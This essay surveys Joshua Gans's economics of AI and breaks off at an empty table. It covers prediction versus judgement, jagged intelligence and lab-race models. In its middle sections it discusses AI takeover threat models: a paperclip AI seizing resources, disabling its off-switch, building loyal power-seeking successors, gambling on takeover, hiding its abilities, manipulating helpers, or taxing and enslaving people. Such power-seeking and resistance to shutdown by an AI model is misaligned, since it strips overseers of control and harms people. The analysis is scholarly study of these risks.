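# Joshua Gans on artificial general intelligence, the control problem and the microeconomics of AI

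## Gans's microeconomics of AI: prediction and judgement

Joshua Gans is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management who writes about the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). He mostly studies ordinary business questions, such as when a firm should use AI and how much it should pay for it. A smaller part of his work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and whether people could keep control of a machine far more capable than themselves. He approaches both topics with small formal models in which a few decision-makers pursue stated goals as well as they can under stated constraints.

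Gans wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), a business book on AI, with two Toronto colleagues, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb. The three also edited the volume that came out of a September 2017 conference on the economics of AI at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Gans has a commercial stake in the subject. In the disclosure to a joint working paper, he and Goldfarb report that Gans is paid as chief economist of the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for young companies, that he co-founded All Day TA, which makes AI teaching assistants, and that he has equity and advisory ties with several start-ups.

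### What a prediction is worth

The central idea is older than the current generation of AI systems. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) starts from the claim that recent progress in AI is progress in machine learning, and that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction. The paper defines prediction broadly, as using the information one has to generate information one lacks, which includes both forecasting next month's sales and putting a name to a face in a photograph. On this account, a prediction is valuable only for what it adds to a decision.

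Suppose a person rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 2 and of getting wet at 10, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home means an average inconvenience of 3, while carrying it always means 2, so a sensible person carries it every day. With a perfect forecast, the person carries it only on rainy days, which reduces the average inconvenience to 30% of 2, or 0.6. The forecast is therefore worth 1.4 a day. A forecast that is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, reduces the average to 0.98 and is worth 1.02. Below about 63% accuracy, a forecast is worth nothing, because the person does better to ignore it and carry the umbrella every day.

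This arithmetic doesn't depend on AI. Nelson and Winter (1960) put dollar values on weather forecasts of varying quality in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*. Agrawal and colleagues also ask how anyone comes to know the 2 and the 10, a question that the standard treatment skips. They call this judgement, which means finding out how much each possible outcome of a decision is worth. In their notation, a decision-maker chooses an action *x* to get the highest expected payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the uncertain state of the world. Decision-makers use prediction to form more precise beliefs about *θ*, and judgement to learn *u*. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgement, and that doing so takes time and effort.

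In the umbrella example, the value of a forecast depends on the payoffs. If getting wet costs only 1, it is better to leave the umbrella at home whatever the weather, so even a perfect forecast is worthless. If getting wet costs 100 (say there is a laptop in the bag), the nine-in-ten forecast is no longer accurate enough to act on, because trusting it costs 3.68 on average, against 2 for carrying the umbrella every day.

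Agrawal and colleagues show this in their baseline model, which has two possible states of the world, a safe action that always pays *S*, and a risky action that pays either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. Before exercising any judgement, the decision-maker thinks the risky action has the same probability *v* of paying *R* in either state. Learning which state holds therefore doesn't affect the choice, because the risky action's expected payoff is *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* in both. The main result they derive from the model is that prediction and judgement are complements (more of one raises the value of the other) as long as judgement is not too difficult.

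In their medical example, a machine reads a scan and reports a 66.6% chance that a mass in the liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. Somebody still has to know what a biopsy is worth in each case. They leave open whether that person should be a radiologist.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, distinguish following a rule, such as carrying an umbrella every day, from making a decision, where the action varies with the prediction. Let the rule be right with probability *p* and the prediction with probability *e*, let *R* − *r* be the loss from a mistake, and let *λ* be the effort of taking in the prediction and acting on it. In the simplest case, switching from the rule is worthwhile when (*e* − *p*)(*R* − *r*) is at least *λ*. But people who live by rules also limit the consequences of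 mistakes with insurance, spare stock or brick walls, and each of these lowers the benefit of adopting AI. They can also hide the uncertainty altogether. For instance, airport terminals full of shops make waiting bearable, so travellers feel less need of a system that predicts how long security will take.

The same 2022 paper contrasts this view with AGI, which it describes as an aspiration of some computer scientists rather than what the preceding decade had delivered. In an extract from *Prediction Machines*, Gans, Goldfarb and Agrawal likewise wrote that prediction does not produce HAL or Skynet, the murderous computers of film. Both remarks predate ChatGPT. Since then, the weak point has been the assumption that the machine predicts and a person does the rest. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) keeps the distinction between prediction and judgement but adds that generative systems also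 lower the cost of producing plausible documents, which somebody must then evaluate. It also examines what happens once evaluation, which is uncomfortably close to the work the original model reserved for people, becomes cheap as well.

### The textbook and Kasy's review

Gans (2025) turns the idea into a full course in *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*. MIT Press published the 434-page, 22-chapter book in December 2025. It opens with the demand side, covering the value of prediction, its substitutes and complements, and automation. The next chapters cover the data that AI needs, followed by several on pricing under competition and monopoly. The last part covers policy, including market power, collusion, privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and bias. Gans focuses throughout on firms and industries and leaves economy-wide effects on jobs and productivity to others.

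No chapter title in the textbook mentions AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk. The nearest are chapter 21, "Regulating Adoption", and chapter 22, "Behavioural and Social Impacts". The chapter on regulating adoption may well discuss serious harms, but the book does not treat loss of control as a topic of its own. Melbourne Business School's profile of Gans lists a 2025 article in *Management Science*, "Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?", so he was publishing on AGI in the year the textbook appeared. A likely reason he kept the subjects apart is that the textbook's framework treats AI as something that only supplies predictions, and so has no goals that could go wrong.

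In *Book review*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) calls the book an excellent introduction to how microeconomists think about AI. Kasy prefers its treatment of AI as information to the more usual approach, which treats AI as a shift in how productive different kinds of worker are and would apply to any technology. Kasy also credits Gans with carefully drawing out the consequences, including the trade-off between full automation and keeping a person involved.

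Kasy's first criticism is that the economic models are still far from actual machine learning. Research on scaling laws, for example, measures how performance improves with data and computing power, which an economist would want to know about the production of AI. Work on differential privacy (methods that let a system learn from many people's records while revealing almost nothing about any one of them) has shown that many learning problems can be solved under that restriction with almost no loss of accuracy. This implies that one person's data barely affects what the system learns, and that what a firm can infer about someone comes largely from other people's data. Kasy concludes that such spillovers are inherent in machine learning, rather than peculiar to certain markets as an economist might have thought.

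A deeper mismatch in the same passage of the review concerns who makes the decision. In machine learning, someone specifies an objective, a set of actions and a source of information, and an algorithm then chooses actions, typically with no person in between, whereas Gans's book centres on a human decision-maker. If a system acts by itself, whoever writes the objective must set the 2 and the 10 beforehand, and so supplies the judgement for everyone the system affects.

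This leads to Kasy's second criticism, that the book gives too little attention to whose objectives an AI pursues. Kasy's example is the social media feed. Its designers may know what it does to mental health or to democracy, but they build it to maximise engagement because engagement sells advertising. Better judgement on their part would not solve this problem. The equivalent in the umbrella example would be a forecaster who earns a commission on umbrellas. Kasy's own book, *The Means of Prediction*, argues that the basic conflicts over AI are between people, not between people and machines, a thesis that Autor (2026) calls "almost self-evidently correct" in a review. So Kasy is not faulting Gans for neglecting rogue AI. The umbrella example leaves out conflicts between people, because the same person pays for the forecast, sets the payoffs and gets wet.

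### Jagged AI

A month before Kasy's review, Gans had posted *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which does borrow from machine learning, including its work on scaling. The paper takes up a familiar complaint that generative AI answers one question very well and then gets a similar-looking one wrong with equal confidence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had named this "jagged intelligence". Gans points to a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

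In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag between pylons. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. If the walker's safety limit is 6 metres, the bridge seems safe by the engineer's average, but the walker is right to refuse to cross.

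Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If points are scattered randomly with density *λ*, the average gap is 1/*λ*, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/*λ*, because long gaps take up more of the line. Squared error within a gap averages one sixth of the gap's length, so a user faces an expected error of 1/(3*λ*), twice what the average gap would suggest. A user who cannot tell good regions from bad should therefore adopt the system only if the error they can tolerate, *q*, is at least 1/(3*λ*). Gans notes that *q* can stand for the user's judgement, since it reflects how serious a mistake would be.

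Doubling the number of pylons shortens every span, to 1 or 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while headline scores rise. The result assumes that new knowledge arrives in the same random pattern as the old. A developer who targeted the weak spots would shorten the long spans first, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement. A user who can see the pylons can cross only the short spans, so even a system that fails the blind test has some value for that user.

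In the later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states the mechanism more generally. A benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, but each organisation has its own mix. The system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Suppose a system errs on 2% of simple contracts and 20% of complicated ones. A benchmark split evenly between them would show an 11% error rate. A law firm whose contracts are 90% complicated would see 18.2%, and one whose contracts are 90% simple would see 3.8%. Because a benchmark can understate or overstate the error rate a buyer will see, Gans proposes that providers publish results by task category so that buyers can weight them by their own mix of tasks.

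### From prediction to control

The AI described so far has no aims. Gans's work on AGI considers AI that does, and draws on an older idea in economics, the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has different goals and whom the principal cannot fully observe, as when shareholders hire a manager. The usual remedies are paying for results, monitoring the agent and keeping the power to dismiss them, but economists still expect some loss from delegation. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that such losses generally grow roughly in proportion to the activity, and so disputes the fear that more capable AI agents would leave their principals worse off.

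Losses stay proportionate only if the principal can still enforce the terms. The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more powerful than whoever switched it on does not act against their interests. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in nearly every field. He thinks the first one might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Even on an isolated computer, it might persuade its keepers to let it out. In a blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), Gans called the situation "definitely" a principal-agent setting and worried that some random engineer could end up activating such a machine.

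The standard illustration is the paperclip scenario, also from Bostrom's 2003 paper. Well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. Without any malice towards people, it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later defended the assumption behind the scenario, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the wider argument that advanced AI would seek power as a means to its goals, whatever they are, and stress that the argument holds only under certain assumptions. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, formally models one of those assumptions, asking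 whether an AI whose only goal is paperclips would choose to let such power develop at all.

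## The paperclip model: why an AI might decline to seek power

Gans first posted the paper in November 2017 and published it in the journal *AI & Society*, volume 41, in 2026.

In standard economic models, people trade only by consent, so the paperclip scenario could hardly get started, because nobody would sell the last of their food and land to a paperclip factory. Gans therefore begins with the jungle economy, a 2007 model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which the stronger take from the weaker. In Gans's version, people's strength *s* runs from 0 to 1, and a person of strength *s* holds *f*(*s*) units of resources. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Using strength uses up no resources, and nobody can join forces with anybody else.

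Gans then adds an AI with a strength above 1. If it still has a use for the last unit of resources in the world, it ends up with all of them (Proposition 1). An AI that runs out of uses earlier leaves the rest alone. Paperclips currently require certain metals and some machinery, so a paperclip maker has no use for most of what people own. But Gans lets the AI spend resources on better technology, which turns more kinds of material into paperclips. It keeps investing until one more unit of investment makes only one more unit of material usable, and if that point never comes, everything becomes raw material.

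### The price of power

A newly activated AI has no special means of taking anything, so Gans sets its initial strength at zero. Reaching strength *s* costs *c*(*s*), and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. The AI values strength only for the resources it brings, so it compares *f*(*s*), the resources it gains by becoming able to rob the next-strongest person, with *c*′(*s*), the cost of that step. If the gain exceeds the cost at every level of strength, the AI raises its strength to the maximum of 1 and takes everything (Proposition 2).

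Suppose everyone holds 3 units, so that *f* = 3 and humanity holds 3 in total, and *c* = *s*². The cost of the next step is then 2*s*, which never rises above 2, so the AI goes to full power. It takes 3 and spends 1, for a net gain of 2. If instead *c* = 3*s*², the cost of the next step is 6*s*, which reaches 3 at *s* = 0.5, so the AI stops there. It takes 1.5 and spends 0.75, for a net gain of 0.75, and the stronger half of humanity keeps what it has. Going to full power would have used up all 3 units the AI took.

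The AI may also be unable to start. It begins with no resources and can use only what it has already taken, so its first step must require none. In the example where gaining power takes fewer resources, needing 0.1 to begin would stop the AI from ever starting, even though full power would still leave it with a net gain of 1.9. Gans notes that philosophers usually avoid this problem by supposing that the AI persuades people to help it or trades its services.

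### A control problem for the AI

So far, the model has let the AI acquire power simply by using resources. Gans thinks it more likely that an AI would have to learn how to gain power, and so would have to improve itself. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with targeted goals (A1), and that gaining power requires power-accumulation capabilities (A2). Given A1, the AI can get those capabilities only by switching on a specialist AI whose goal is power. For example, a research AI might specialise in turning wood into metal fit for paperclips, while a power-accumulating AI might specialise in attacking buildings and pulling them down for their metal.

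The case for A1 is the division of labour, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. That is a good reason to expect specialists to learn faster, but A1 requires that learning be impossible without them, which Gans acknowledges is an assumption. If the paperclip AI could gain strength by itself, but less efficiently, Proposition 2 would still apply with a higher cost. In the example with *c* = *s*², the AI would still take everything if the cost were almost 50% higher. At ten times the cost, it would stop at a strength of 0.15, so it would still rob the weakest 15% of people.

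Gans then defines the control problem in a way that fits any agent who switches on an AI. The agent has a control problem if three things are true:

- the AI's interests differ from the agent's;
- the AI wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker hold between them;
- the AI is stronger than the agent.

An agent in this position loses everything. Keeping an off-switch doesn't help, because an AI that wants to go on making paperclips has a reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an AI that willingly leaves the off-switch with a person, because the person may know something it doesn't. Gans responds that this AI shares the person's interests, so there was no control problem to solve.

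The agent in the definition need not be human. Suppose the paperclip AI considers switching on a power specialist, whose only goal is strength. The specialist would spend everything it gets on becoming stronger, and because the paperclip AI has a strength of zero, any strength would be enough to rob it. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off, which lets it make some. This is Proposition 3, which holds for every AI whose goal is something other than power.

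Gans argues that requiring the specialist to hand over whatever it doesn't need would change nothing. In the example with *c* = *s*², a strength of 1 is enough to beat everybody and would leave 2 units for paperclips. But a machine that maximises strength would continue to about 1.73, using all 3 units and leaving nothing to hand over. The specialist is a threat even when a full takeover would take too many resources, because it only has to rob the AI that made it.

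The paperclip AI will, however, switch on research AIs, because they gain no strength and it can therefore withhold resources from them. A research AI would not switch on a power specialist, because it would lose its own resources by doing so.

This argument requires the AI to have a good deal of foresight. Gans stipulates that the paperclip AI is superintelligent, in the sense that it understands self-improvement and all its implications. An AI that could build a power specialist without foreseeing what would follow would build one.

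### Trade, and the people who want power

Gans infers that such AIs stay powerless and get resources only through voluntary trade, and that a paperclip AI therefore cannot make people worse off. He connects this with proposals to bar AIs from owning property. It had been unclear how to enforce property rules against a superintelligence, but an AI with little power may gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around them, which would make the rules self-enforcing.

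Even if the AI only trades voluntarily, it doesn't follow that nobody is worse off. The person who sells steel to the AI gains, but everyone else who needs steel now pays more for it. It is also hard to say where trade ends and power begins. When Gans introduces the cost of power, he has in mind methods ranging from innovative ways of trading to violence. An AI that was superhumanly good at persuading people to sell could do a lot of damage through trades that are all formally voluntary. If that talent counts as power, A2 means that the AI would need a specialist to develop it and so would decline. Otherwise, confining the AI to trade is less reassuring.

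Proposition 3 also leaves out people who build a power-seeking AI directly. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, Gans (2018) warned that such people may be a greater existential threat than a paperclip AI. They would face the same control problem, and if they understood it they would refrain too. But *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* assumes that some human will activate a dangerous AI anyway, so Proposition 3 is reassuring only if AIs are more careful than the people who build them.

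### Could the AI build a loyal successor?

The power specialist in Proposition 3 has about the worst goal its maker could have chosen. One might expect a superintelligence to write a better one, such as getting strong enough to seize resources, handing them over, and then stopping.

Gans anticipates this. People have a control problem because they can't write everything they want into an AI's goal, much as the parties to a business deal can't write everything into a contract. A superintelligence might manage better, but its offspring would still have to decide when the job was done. Switching off is irreversible, so the offspring stays on if it thinks there is any chance that its maker still needs it. It also keeps accumulating power if it thinks there is any chance that it needs more, using resources that would otherwise have become paperclips. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's point that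 an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be sure of its count, and might use up the world checking. Gans concludes that the offspring would again have different interests from its maker and be stronger than it.

This shows that the paperclip AI would lose something by delegating, but Proposition 3 requires that it lose everything. In the example with *c* = *s*², full power leaves 2 units after costs. If the offspring kept half of that as insurance, the paperclip AI would still receive 1, which could easily be more than it would earn by trade. It would lose everything only if there were no limit to how much insurance the offspring wanted.

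For the paperclip AI, copying its own goal into an offspring looks simpler than drafting a new one. The AI already runs on software that somehow gives it that goal, and an offspring with exactly the same goal would have no conflict of interest with its maker, assuming the AI wants there to be paperclips and doesn't mind who makes them. But the goal may not sit in a separate piece of code that the AI can lift out and put into a better machine. Copying itself whole would make the AI surer that the goal carries over, but the copy would be no more capable than the original.

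Still, a large number of equals can be powerful. In the discussion under *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, a LessWrong post, one commenter points out that AIs can run more copies of themselves. Another replies that copies can behave much more like separate beings than expected, and may not stay in agreement. The jungle economy model can't address this question because it excludes coalitions, and a thousand copies working together would be a coalition.

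A third commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* expects AIs to find the whole problem substantially easier than people do, because they think any two machine-learning processes produce minds more like each other than like human minds. Gans holds that the control problem is as salient for an AI as for a human, though he doesn't rule out that an AI would have some advantage in controlling other AIs. His argument still holds if that advantage is small, but fails if it is large enough for the AI to solve the problem.

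Gans makes his biggest concession over A1. An integrated AI, one that could learn and grow while committing itself to its original goal, would need no offspring. Gans writes that the control problem then returns and Proposition 2 applies again. He says that his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible, and that researchers and philosophers should concentrate on this question. *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* offers one reason for doubt: an AI developing dangerous capabilities might worry about changing its own goals without noticing.

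An AI with that worry could improve more slowly. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion expects it to prefer learning and extra hardware over creating new versions of itself. The same person concludes that such an AI would be less interested in turning against people early and more interested in doing so late, once it had become an essential part of society.

The restraint might also be temporary. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* suggests that keeping its own goals stable through self-improvement may well be easier for an AI than giving an AI human values is for people. If so, the AI would solve its problem first and lose one of its main reasons for restraint. The post considers whether people and an AI could work on both problems together as a trade, and judges this very unlikely to succeed, partly because the AI could hide its abilities and manipulate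 its helpers. Gans's paperclip AI might not need human help. It can safely switch on research AIs, and nothing in the model prevents it from having them study how to control a power specialist.

### The gamble

The AI might take the risk even without a solution. *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* says that the paperclip AI must be "100 percent certain" of staying in control before it develops dangerous capabilities, but a machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips would not need certainty. Suppose its safe output is 1, success with a loyal offspring yields *N*, and failure yields nothing. If *p* is the chance that the offspring is loyal, the gamble yields *pN* on average, so the AI takes it whenever *p* is greater than 1/*N*. If taking over the world would mean a million times as many paperclips, any chance above one in a million is enough.

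Proposition 3 avoids this calculation because it treats betrayal as certain. The closest Gans's paper comes to a reply is its argument about the nervous offspring, which gives a reason to think that *p* is low. But *p* would have to be extraordinarily low to fall below 1/*N* when the prize is most of the planet.

The AI's attitude to risk provides a better defence. Gans assumes only that extra resources never make the AI worse off, and doesn't say how much it values the billionth paperclip compared with the first. If value rises with the square root of output, the threshold becomes 1/√*N*, or one in a thousand when *N* is a million. If the safe output already gives the AI 90% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, it gambles only when the chance of success is above 90%. But the paperclip maximiser of the usual story values every paperclip equally, so its threshold stays at 1/*N*.

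Gans's model also contains only one paperclip AI. If a thousand such AIs all gambled, each with an independent 0.1% chance of producing a loyal power specialist, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%.

### Thompson's case for restraint

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, offers another economic argument for restraint, in which having several superintelligences looks more attractive. It describes Gans's paper as a rare exception in a literature that otherwise assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Thompson then drops the assumption Gans relies on and supposes that the AI is strong enough to control any AI it creates. This AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson asks whether the AI will trade for it or steal it.

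If a government can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI trades instead of stealing. Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI takes only a share and lets them stay. An AI without rivals has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. It can expect to take from everything people will ever produce, so it loses by ruining them.

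Let *S* be what the AI gets by stealing everything today, *L* the little it can steal in each later period from people who no longer have a reason to work, and *T* what it gets in every period if it only taxes. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. In Thompson's model, the AI taxes if *δ*(*S* − *L*) is at least *S* − *T*. With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *L* = 1, it taxes if *δ* is at least 4/9. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed making AIs short-sighted so that they don't seek power, but Thompson warns that this could backfire.

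The last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only enough to live on, there is nothing worth stealing, and an AI that wants zinc has to pay for it in advance, which it will do if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. However, the model treats humanity as a single player, and billions of separate people would find it much harder to hold back production together.

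Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But the tax result depends on *T* being greater than *L*, meaning that the AI gains more from people as producers than it could get after ruining them. Thompson's reason is comparative advantage: even an AI that is better than people at mining zinc has better things to do, so it gains by leaving the mining to them. That shows that human work would have some value to the AI, but not that it would be worth more than the land, food and energy people use. If robots on the same land could supply more zinc than the tax brings in, *L* would be greater than *T*, and no amount of patience would make taxing the better choice. For an AI that needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests paying it to limit the damage it does, but it is unclear what people would pay with or who would enforce the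 deal.

Gans and Thompson also define a good outcome differently. In Gans's model, people keep what they own unless they choose to sell it. Thompson considers catastrophe avoided if the AI leaves people enough to go on producing, even if it enslaves them and provides food and healthcare as long as doing so increases what it can extract. Patience also has opposite effects in the two arguments. It stops Thompson's AI from taking everything at once, but an equally patient version of Gans's paperclip AI would lose little by waiting until its research AIs had worked out how to build a power specialist it could trust.

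## Two policy models: safety-minded labs and delayed adoption

In the paperclip model, any restraint comes from the AI itself. Two later papers by Gans treat harm from AI as a real possibility and examine what people could do about it. One considers whether a lab with a safety mission can keep dangerous products off the market, and the other whether society should delay adopting AI until it knows more about the harms.

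### The safety-minded lab

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned to the job under a new board. A few weeks later, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, Gans asked whether a lab with a social mission could control AGI even if everything OpenAI believed about the world were true. Those beliefs were that AGI is possible, that a safe version would be cheap to make, and that some funders would accept lower profits to get it. Gans's answer was "a pretty definitive NO".

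*Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, a 2023 NBER working paper, formally models competition between a lab set up by socially minded funders and a firm that cares only about profit. The lab wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible but has to cover its costs. Some users will pay more for an unrestricted product than for a safe one, and the others don't care which they get. The lab and the firm first race to develop AGI. If the lab wins, the firm decides whether to pay to follow. If it does, the two compete for users.

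In an invented example, 100 users would each pay 6 for safe AGI. Thirty of them would pay 4 more for the unrestricted version, 20 would pay 2 more, and 50 are indifferent. Serving a user costs nothing. A for-profit firm with no competitors sells safe AGI at 6 and unrestricted AGI at 10, and takes in 720. It offers the safe version only because this lets it charge the keenest users more without losing everyone else. The lab sells only safe AGI, so it would take in 600 even as a monopolist. The firm has more to gain from reaching AGI first, and Gans predicts that it will.

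Suppose the lab develops AGI first anyway. If following would cost the firm more than it could then earn, it stays out, and the funders get what they wanted. Gans thinks the firm will more likely follow, selling only the unrestricted version. If the lab charges 1.5 to recover some of its costs, the firm's most profitable price is 3.5, which attracts 50 users. That is 20 more than when the firm was the only seller, because competition has made unrestricted AGI cheaper. A lab that foresees this has no reason to race hard, so the for-profit firm wins the race either way.

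In the 2023 abstract, the lab has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI once it has competitors, and it "cannot preempt" them. Gans (2025) published the work in *Management Science* as *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, with a changed abstract. There the lab can minimise unrestricted use, but only "at a prohibitive financial cost", so it "does not preempt" the for-profit firms.

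The 2025 wording thus turns an impossibility into a question of money. In the example, giving safe AGI away would cut the number of unrestricted users back to 30, and to win over those 30 the lab would have to pay every user about 4, or 400 in total. A funder who could afford that might never have to pay it, since the threat of doing so might be enough to keep the firm out. Richer funders would make no difference under the 2023 wording, but the 2025 wording leaves room for a government prepared to lose money. That fits the end of Gans's blog post, where he concludes that lasting safety points to a global, government-run effort.

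### What the lab model leaves out

Nobody in Gans's model pays extra for safety. That may be realistic for people who dislike having a chatbot refuse their requests, but a hospital or a bank could well pay more for a system that is less likely to cause trouble. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that build competing products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its spending.

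Harm in Gans's model also grows with the use of unrestricted AGI. This assumption suits fraud or cyberattacks, where each additional user adds some risk, but not the paperclip scenario, in which a single machine is enough to cause disaster. If the main danger lies in how developers build AGI, a cautious developer may be useful even if it never wins many customers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this danger with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In some of the environments the paper considers, a cautious public entrant improves welfare, as do consolidation and commitment devices. This is the clearest contrast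 with Gans's result, and it arises because the model places the risk in development.

Gans's for-profit firm never wants to stop, but some real developers say they might. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and further development risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

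If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. In the version of the model where stopping together is always best, they are certain to do so if each has too little trust that the other is rational. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop. In Gans's model a safety-minded lab can influence its rivals only through its prices, but in this setting it could also do so by stopping where they can see it. This mechanism depends on the firms having something to lose from a disaster, as Fudenberg and Koh's do, and would be much weaker for harms that fall on other people.

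A lab might also influence its rivals' safety standards, but Gans leaves out this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence on how well these work over time. It also warns that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, which is closer to Gans's view.

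Regulation is the larger omission. In the example, a tax of more than 4 on each unrestricted user would remove the product from the market without a lab's help. Liability could have a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that private liability, if correctly designed, can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. Gans also makes the generous assumption that the lab's mission never weakens. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit.

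### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

The second paper is about when to adopt AI. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter calling on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That July, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) worked out when adopting AI slowly would make economic sense.

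In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be a disaster, it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems. Society should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as it becomes more confident, slowly at first and then faster.

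In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and if one happened, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so 40 years without one reduce the chance to about 3%. When the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. When the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and a short delay loses little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

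Private firms would adopt faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

They also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. They say this is mostly for simplicity, and that people can recognise many misuses before a full rollout. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption "may facilitate learning".

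### Gans's reply

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) builds a model around that possibility. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use AI. The paper appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

The model has two periods. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period, sees whether any harm appears, and chooses again in the second. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm appears in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption. Under lab learning, that chance is fixed, whatever the rate of adoption.

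To illustrate (the numbers are not Gans's), suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 20% chance of also causing a harm of 4 per period. Adopting now yields 0.2 on average in the first period, because the expected harm is 0.8. If society can withdraw a harmful AI, the second period yields 0.8 on average, for a total of 1.0. If it can't, the second period yields another 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Waiting gives up the first period. If society learns in the meantime whether the AI is harmful, it adopts only if the AI is safe, which yields 0.8 on average. Otherwise it faces the original gamble, worth 0.2.

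| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
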